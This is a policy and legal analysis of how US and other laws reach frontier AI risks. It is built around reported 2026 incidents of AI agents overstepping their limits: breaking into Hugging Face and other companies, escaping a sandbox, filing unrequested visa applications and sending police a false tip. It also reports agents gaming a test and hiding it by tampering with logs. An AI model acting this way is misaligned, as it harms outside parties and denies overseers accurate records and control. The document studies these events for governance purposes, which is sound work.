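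On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department said the rule would burden companies with paperwork and damage relations with other countries. Most of the public debate had been about the rule's controls on chips. Neither the rescission nor the debate cast much doubt on the department's legal power to control model weights, so a later administration could try again.

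### The FTC's first demand to OpenAI

The FTC used a more ordinary power, the civil investigative demand. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had harmed consumers through poor data security or through false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. It also asked about the March 2023 data breach that had preceded Italy's block on ChatGPT.

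The FTC announced no charges against OpenAI in the three years after its demand, and never said publicly what it had found.

### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted on outside systems during testing or internal use. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes three cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more that were less like hacking.

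| Developer | What its agents did | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI published a report and allowed an outside investigation |
| OpenAI | Breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox a month after discovering it, and later apologized |
| Google | Hacked three companies during an outside lab's test | Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |
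| Anthropic | Submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department instead of filling in a practice form | Anthropic told the department in October |
| Anthropic | Sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July | Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

By early December, no US agency had announced that any of these incidents broke the law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of such events from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers and the breached companies, not through mandatory reporting.

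Newer AI laws didn't clearly cover the incidents either. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's 2025 law on frontier models. OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, which judged the report inadequate and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach.

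In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's new plan for overseeing frontier models had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released.

### Ferguson on tools and their owners

Discussing these incidents at a Reuters event on September 25, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was too early for new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson said regulators should first see whether consumer protection and product liability law were enough. He also criticized companies for talking about agents as if they were people. He said nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

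Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed holding Rytr responsible for what its customers might do with its software. The two views are compatible, because in most of the 2026 incidents the developer was running the agent itself and no dishonest customer was involved.

His comparison is less helpful when an agent does something nobody told it to do, as with the visa applications. The FTC could still argue that the developer set up the test carelessly, since Section 5 doesn't require intent to cause harm. The agency might have more trouble showing substantial injury to consumers, because Hugging Face is a company and Fischer and Presta say most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

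Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story." Zweifel-Keegan thinks this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need detailed logs of who authorized an agent's task and what limits it had. That seems too strong, because a conference remark isn't binding. But a company that can't reconstruct what its agent did will struggle to answer an investigator's questions.

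### The accord of September 29

Four days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to four layers of controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and says it includes oversight by company boards. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for both internal and external reviews.

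Trump has called the accord "morally binding," which suggests that it isn't legally binding. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the FTC could enforce it indirectly. If a company publicly promises to do something and doesn't, the promise may have deceived its customers. The agency would need a definite promise to compare with what the company did, so a promise of a yearly outside audit would be much easier to enforce than a promise of strong internal controls. But a company could openly leave the accord and stop making the promise.

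### The FTC's investigation

On September 30, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called the investigation the first major US regulatory action following the reports of rogue AI. But the FTC had opened it before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. So the agency had some other reason to investigate, which it hasn't explained publicly.

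METR's inclusion is puzzling because Section 5 mostly doesn't apply to genuine nonprofits. The FTC may only want METR's evidence, since it can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who might have relevant information, whether or not it could sue them.

In mid-October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about potential violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic disclosed the demand in a securities filing later that month.

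The FTC can demand documents without accusing a company of wrongdoing, and by early December it had not charged either company. Even so, these demands may be the most useful old power any US agency has used on frontier developers so far. The FTC can use them to require a company to hand over internal documents about a model it has never released, if those documents bear on the investigation.

If the FTC does bring a case, marketing is probably the easiest place to start. The agency could compare each company's public statements about its safeguards with what that company's staff had written about them. A case about unsafe testing would need a theory of unfairness that no court has considered, and an order specific enough to survive a challenge like LabMD's.

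### The demand for incident reports

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported the creation of a new White House task force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Ferguson is one of its three other leaders.

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised its systems. The next day, the task force said all AI companies must report security incidents involving their models and fix the problems. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI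 developers.

The task force named no penalty or means of enforcement. Its leaders warned only that late notice and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### What law supports the demand?

A president can't create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents like these. The task force's demand therefore looks more like a strong request than a rule.

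The administration could make reporting mandatory under the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting order. The president would need to issue a new order or regulation that tied the reports to national defense. This would be politically awkward because Trump revoked the earlier requirement, but the legal argument might be stronger now that AI agents have entered government systems.

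The FTC could also use Section 6(b), the power it used to study companion chatbots. This power resembles the one NHTSA used to make carmakers report crashes. An FTC order could define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it, and a company that ignored the order could face daily penalties. The agency would normally need clearance from the White House budget office to send the same questions to ten or more companies, but there are few enough frontier developers that it could write to fewer than ten.

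Without either step, the demand depends on the government's leverage. The same administration buys AI services from these companies and is investigating two of them, so they have good reasons to cooperate whether or not the law requires it.

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan reported that it discussed no new laws or rules. It asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other incidents.

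The next day, three agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced agents. Hoefer explains that they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that undermine the limits or human oversight its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, unless the main cause was an outsider manipulating the agent. The agencies also invite reports of near misses, which NHTSA has declined to require from carmakers.

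This definition would cover far more than California's threshold does, including incidents during internal deployment. A developer that ignores it breaks no law.

### Does reporting bring protection?

Hoefer points out that under any such system, a regulator or an injured person could sue a company using the same facts that make its report useful: what failed, when the company noticed, and what its engineers knew. Companies have a particular reason to worry because Ferguson helps lead the task force that wants the reports and also runs the agency investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

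Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) says the task force's November 12 meeting was about encouraging providers of critical infrastructure to give details of attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, likewise describes reports from critical sectors about AI-powered attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a November news post by a software company, is weaker evidence for its broader claim that the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months for AI developers that report incidents.

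A power company that reports an attack is usually the victim, while a developer that reports a rogue agent may be admitting that it caused the incident. Protecting the power company does the public little harm, but protecting the developer could make it harder for people harmed by its agent to get compensation, although it might also encourage developers to report more incidents.

A White House memo from December seems to explain the 12-month figure. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the memo gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting of cyber threats and eases liability for companies. This appears to be a deadline for agencies, not a year of immunity for AI developers. Frontier developers may still benefit when they report attacks on themselves, but the evidence doesn't show that they have any protection when their own models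 carry out attacks. A White House memo also can't stop private lawsuits.

### The Justice Department's guidance

In a nine-page memo on December 3, the Justice Department told prosecutors how to judge the internal controls of companies that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that the memo "creates no new legal obligations" and that the department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors will apply the same principles to AI as to anything else a company makes or uses.

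The memo says that unplanned behavior by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for willful participation or willful blindness, which roughly means deliberately avoiding the truth. They would have little reason to charge a developer whose agent broke into another company's system during a test if the developer stopped the test and investigated. The risk of prosecution would be much greater if the developer's engineers had warned that this kept happening and managers had turned off the monitoring to avoid learning more. Prosecutors would still need a crime to charge, and the main federal hacking law requires intentional access, which is hard to prove when an agent acted without instructions.

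Companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorized to do, how they track risks, and how managers learn of incidents. Telling a model to follow the law isn't enough to show that a company's controls work. In Department of Justice (2026), Stephen Weiss, who helps lead the department's AI task force, also urges companies to monitor their agents in real time and welcome independent testing.

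Unlike the White House demand, the memo gives companies a reason to report incidents. Prosecutors may treat prompt detection and self-reporting as strong evidence that a company's controls were working, even if they failed to prevent the misconduct. This benefit is limited to criminal cases. The memo doesn't bind the FTC, a state or a private plaintiff, and a later attorney general could withdraw it.

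### Suits by the states

Lawsuits have become more important because the White House prefers them to new rules for keeping AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Several states sued OpenAI together on October 14. Florida has sued separately, accusing the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. The states still have to prove their allegations.

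Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general wants a court to bar OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails. The second request is much broader than anything a federal agency has sought from a frontier developer, because it covers how OpenAI builds models, not just how it sells them, and could apply to a model that OpenAI never releases.

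A judge is also more likely to refuse this request, even if Florida proves its allegations. The alleged harm came from young people's conversations with ChatGPT, so a ban on offering it to minors fits that harm fairly closely. An order covering the development of every model would need a stronger connection to the harm. The judge would also have to specify who may supply the guardrails and what they must prevent, or OpenAI could object that the order is too vague to obey. And OpenAI does much of its development in California, so a Florida court may hesitate to supervise that work.

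## Which frontier-model risks does existing law miss?

In December 2026, House Republicans complained that the federal government wasn't enforcing existing laws against AI companies, while Democrats wanted new ones (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026). The Republicans have a point about some risks, but enforcement wouldn't help much with others, because the older laws barely cover them.

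In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, considered whether federal officials could track and license the most capable models without new legislation. Its short answer, in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, was no. LawAI saw some promise in narrower uses of existing powers, including safety conditions in federal contracts. It expected courts to uphold those conditions, but a developer could avoid them by declining federal contracts.

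The table below compares seven kinds of older law with five risks. "Reached" means an agency could use the law against the risk in a fairly ordinary way. "Arguable" means the agency would need an untested reading of the law or could address only part of the risk. "Missed" means a developer could create the risk without giving the agency grounds to act under that law.

| Law | Help with biological or cyber attacks | Agents exceeding their instructions | Dangerous internal deployment | False safety claims | AI that speeds its own development |
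|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Arguable: careless release may be unfair | Arguable: careless testing may be unfair | Arguable: harm to consumers must be likely | Reached: ordinary deception | Missed: no consumer injury to point to |
| Securities law | Missed: describing the risk is enough | Missed: describing the risk is enough | Missed: describing the risk is enough | Reached: if investors would care | Missed: describing the risk is enough |
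| Defense Production Act | Arguable: can demand test results; blocking release is doubtful | Arguable: can demand incident reports | Arguable: can demand reports on unreleased models | Missed: doesn't cover claims to the public | Arguable: can demand reports on automated research |
| Export controls | Arguable: cover unpublished weights, not published ones | Missed: usually nothing is exported | Arguable: foreign staff may need a license | Missed: don't cover claims to the public | Missed: control transfers, not research |
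| Computer-crime law | Arguable: reaches the hacker, but the developer only if it meant to help | Arguable: perhaps nobody intended the access | Missed: no crime before a break-in | Missed: covers access, not claims | Missed: developers may use their own computers |
| Data protection | Missed: the danger isn't about personal data | Arguable: if the agent takes personal data | Arguable: if the work uses personal data | Arguable: only claims about personal data | Missed: sets no limit on research |
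| Product-safety law | Missed: no agency covers general-purpose models | Arguable: only in products such as cars and medical devices | Missed: no product on the market | Arguable: only claims about regulated products | Missed: no product on the market |

Existing law works best against false claims. Elsewhere, agencies would mostly have to stretch a law or settle for collecting information.

### Who has to get hurt, and when

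Many older laws protect specific groups, such as borrowers, investors or, under Section 5, consumers. A frontier model could hurt people who have nothing to do with its developer. This limits the FTC less because it has interpreted "consumer" broadly. The people whose movements Gravy Analytics sold weren't its customers, and the buyers whom Cox Media Group deceived were small businesses. The FTC could argue that a member of the public whose finances or health suffer because of a careless release is a consumer too. But the further a case is from ordinary commerce, the more a judge may doubt that Congress meant the FTC to handle it. LawAI reports that commentators have called the unfairness test an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development.

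Many of these laws also apply only after an injury, which is too late to prevent a pandemic. The ban on unfair practices is an exception because it covers practices "likely" to cause substantial injury, but the worst outcomes may not be likely enough to qualify.

Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a developer $10 million and remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that costs consumers $50 billion. The testing would prevent an expected loss of $50 million, five times its cost. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that considers both the probability and the size of the harm. On that approach, skipping the extra month looks unfair. But in a preliminary order in LabMD's case in 2016, the Eleventh Circuit said that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. A judge who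 agreed would reject the case because the attack was improbable, without considering the size of the harm.

### Reasonable care without a rulebook

A developer accused of carelessness could say that nobody had told it what precautions to take. The hotel company Wyndham tried this defense after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. They stole payment card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. According to the FTC, Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls properly.

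The FTC had no regulation requiring these precautions, but the court let the case proceed. It noted that the agency had published its complaints against other companies and, in 2007, a security guide for businesses. By the third attack, Wyndham also knew about the first two. The court rejected the argument that only the hackers were to blame, because a company can be liable for foreseeable harm that someone else causes more directly.

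That last point would help the FTC against a developer whose model criminals misuse. But since setting aside the Rytr order, the agency has wanted facts showing that the developer knew or should have known about the misuse. LawAI suggests that the FTC could approach AI safety as it approached data security, by suing careless developers one at a time and seeking settlements that require good practices and outside audits.

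The comparison is weakest on what counts as good practice. When Wyndham settled in December 2015, it agreed to yearly audits against the payment card industry's security standard, so the FTC didn't have to invent one. Frontier developers have no standard that is as widely accepted, and an order that required only "reasonable" safety could fail as the order against LabMD did.

The FTC would have a better chance against a developer that had ignored a warning. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May 2026, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The FTC would still have to show that the May activity made the later attack foreseeable.

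### A model with no single use

Medical device law depends on a product's intended use, but a frontier model has no specific one. The same model might help one user design a vaccine and another make a virus more dangerous, and its developer will advertise only the beneficial use. NHTSA can treat foreseeable misuse as part of a defect, which would suit this problem much better, but it has authority only over vehicles and their equipment.

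Laws against weapons focus on what a person knew. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to knowingly assist a foreign state or an organization in developing a biological weapon, and it lets the government sue to stop such help before anyone has built anything. LawAI considers whether releasing a model that is useful for making weapons could count as assistance, but it found no precedent for such a suit and doubts that courts would find that the developer acted "knowingly."

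Like the publisher of a microbiology textbook, a developer knows that some unidentified person might misuse its product. The government's argument would be stronger if the developer's own tests had shown that the model gave novices serious help, and the developer had released it without safeguards anyway. Even then, the biological weapons law may not cover help to a lone attacker, whereas the equivalent law on chemical weapons covers assistance to "any person."

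Export controls can work faster, because the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a particular kind of transfer immediately by writing to a company, as it did with Nvidia's chips in August 2022. According to LawAI, showing controlled software to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. A control on model weights could therefore affect who may work on an unreleased model, but it wouldn't make the model safer when American staff use it.

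These export controls mostly don't reach published model weights. If the government tried to extend them, it would have to overcome court decisions from the 1990s that struck down export rules on publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the government might have a stronger case with weights, because weights control what a computer does and people can't read them.

The government has also held back models even though no law obviously lets it license them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that in June 2026 federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A request works only as long as the company complies, and delaying a release doesn't restrict what the developer does internally. During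 an internal test that summer, a version of GPT-5.6 was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

### Computer-crime law and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment" (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

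Substituting software for an employee matters because a company is generally responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. Courts treat the employee's intent as the company's, but they have no settled way to do that with software, so prosecutors would need to find a person who meant to break in. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

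Two CFAA offenses don't require intent to cause damage. One requires only recklessness, and the other covers even damage that nobody intended or foresaw. But both apply only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, so intent remains an obstacle. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent may have no malicious aim and may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods its developer never authorized.

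Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagreed. He said only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known what its agents might do. He thinks that after several incidents, another would at least be "knowing."

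Kajunju's argument has some force, especially when a developer runs many agents. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into an outside system. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, so the developer could hardly claim to be surprised when one happened.

But the law usually distinguishes between expecting some accident and intending a particular act. A construction company may know that somebody will probably get hurt on a large project without intending to hurt anyone. Knowing that an accident is likely is good evidence of carelessness, which the CFAA's access offenses don't punish. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if an engineer saw that an agent was inside another company's system and let it continue.

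On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law over the Hugging Face incident. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for money (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit." The judge may first have to decide whether a group whose own systems weren't hacked can sue.

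Ohm suggested strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. In these most serious cases, nobody would have to prove fault or a guilty mind. His rule probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody was hurt. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, favored the broader principle that "if you break it, you pay for it."

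### Promises a company can take back

The FTC can hold a company to its own safety standard even when there is no accepted one. Suppose a developer promises on its website that it won't use a new model in-house until outside experts have tested it for a month. If the developer skips the test while the promise is still posted, the FTC can bring a deception case. It would presume that an explicit promise matters to customers, although the developer could reply that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality, not for how its maker tests other models.

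Now suppose the developer announces on June 1 that it is dropping the promise, then deploys an untested model on June 2. The promise was true until the developer dropped it, and the announcement misleads nobody. The FTC could still act if the developer had kept advertising the promise after deciding to abandon it, or had buried the change where customers wouldn't see it. Otherwise, the agency would have little basis for a case.

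The FTC has limited such reversals in privacy cases. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' data, then changed its policy and applied the new version to data it already held. The agency treated this retroactive change as unfair even though the new policy was public. The same reasoning might protect customers who paid for a year's service because of a safety promise, and perhaps entitle them to a refund. It fits promises about future models poorly, because customers have not yet given the company anything comparable to the data Gateway already held.

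The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Enforcing such promises more strictly could discourage companies from making them. A binding order, such as an FTC settlement, is more durable than a promise because a company can't cancel it on its own.

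### Research that speeds itself up

None of the older laws treats fast research as a harm. If a model designs its own successor on its developer's computers, no consumer has lost anything, no weights have left the country, and nobody has broken into a computer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the possible result as an "intelligence explosion," a rapid rise in capability once AI fully automates AI research. A regulator that waited for an injury might then face a much more capable system than the one it started investigating.

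The Defense Production Act is the most useful older law for these risks. A president could use it to require developers to report how much of their research their models do. Section 708 also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help national defense, and companies that follow one get a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI notes that rivals could use such an agreement to pause larger training runs or agree on their pace. This would remove one legal obstacle to slowing down together, but each company would still have to agree.

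### Who would know?

An agency can't use any of these laws if it never hears about the problem. Federal law imposes no general duty on developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, and securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The FTC can demand documents, but it has to know enough to ask for them.

OpenAI let researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident, but restricted the investigation. According to Mission Local, they could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 through July 13. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An agency that could compel disclosure wouldn't have to accept such limits.

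GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and having independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also recommends specifying which records developers must keep, because investigators need logs to reconstruct an agent's actions. In this case, even the surviving logs may have been unreliable. Liu reported that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test, including by interfering with logs.

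Agencies also lack expertise, and not only those staffed mainly by lawyers. LawAI points out that the Department of Health and Human Services understands pathogens but lacks the resources and technical knowledge to oversee frontier models in general. LawAI also identifies the Defense Production Act as a partial remedy, because it lets agency heads hire some people outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. This could help the government recruit AI experts, though the government would still have to compete with the laboratories' salaries.

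### One break-in under seven laws

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model a hacking test on its own computers. The model escapes from the test environment, breaks into a 20-person firm that sells weather maps, and deletes files that cost $200,000 to replace. Nobody is hurt, and the firm holds no personal data. The firm isn't a customer of the developer, and none of the developer's employees told the model to attack it.

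- **Section 5.** The FTC could treat the small firm as a consumer that had no way to avoid the injury. The developer would argue that hacking tests make models safer. The FTC could reply that better isolation would have kept that benefit without the damage. It might win an order about future tests, but it generally couldn't fine the developer for a first violation.
- **Securities law.** A loss of $200,000 is trivial to a company worth billions, though the escape itself might matter to investors. The SEC would have a case if the developer had told investors that its models had never left their test environments. If the developer had said nothing misleading, the agency probably couldn't act.
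- **Defense Production Act.** The president could order developers to report such incidents. The order wouldn't compensate the firm, and no such order was in force in early December 2026.
- **Export controls.** These would be irrelevant unless the model had copied its own weights to a server abroad. If the weights were under control, the developer might then face a civil penalty, because those penalties generally don't require intent. But the Commerce Department gave up its general control on weights in 2025.
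- **Computer-crime law.** Prosecutors would need someone who intended the access. The firm could bring a civil suit under the CFAA, since its loss is well above the $5,000 that such suits usually require, but it would also have to prove a violation and therefore intent.
- **Data protection.** With no personal data involved, this law wouldn't apply. If the firm had held European customers' records, it might have had to notify a regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach. The victim would then have had a clearer duty to report the attack than the developer whose model carried it out.
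- **Product-safety law.** The developer hasn't sold anything, and the model isn't part of a car or a medical device.

Liu reports that Ohm mentioned negligence, product liability and consumer protection law. The firm's best option is probably to sue for negligence, which doesn't require a sale or an intent to break in. But courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses without injury or property damage, and they might disagree about whether deleted files are property.

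The firm would also need to find out whose model attacked it. Hugging Face detected and announced the breach days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED. A weather-map company with no security team might never learn who was responsible, which is one reason GovAI wants better ways to trace agents to their operators.

### What the new AI laws cover

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses several of these gaps and applies even without a consumer or a sale. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use and, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Developers must not lie about those risks or about whether they are following their framework. The state attorney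 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

SB 53 also gives published commitments more legal force than Section 5 does, because it requires developers to have a framework and the state doesn't have to show that customers relied on it. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the changes within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intentions" without requiring proof that the safeguards work.

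California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). Developers have to report an incident if such a risk materializes. They have to report a loss of control of a model, or the theft of its weights, only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators in August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold."

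Snow is clearly right about most of the definition, since there was no known death or injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. The provision on deception is more debatable. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior," and KQED reports that this exclusion covers OpenAI's test. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether agents would tamper with its logs. The state could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply, though it would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

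New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but define incidents in essentially the same way, so, as Fischer and Presta point out, they would probably miss the same ones.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission can fine them or, if necessary, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty to report depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident." The Act's definition covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, but it may not cover the Hugging Face attack. The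 Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. An explanatory passage also suggests that the Act may not cover a model used only for a developer's internal work, if that work isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights.

In November 2026 California officials proposed filling several of the remaining gaps. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes their recommendations, which include state safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. These powers wouldn't depend on a sale, a deceived customer or an intent to break the law, so the state could act on the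 weather-map incident before the model reached the firm. In early December the proposals were still only recommendations.
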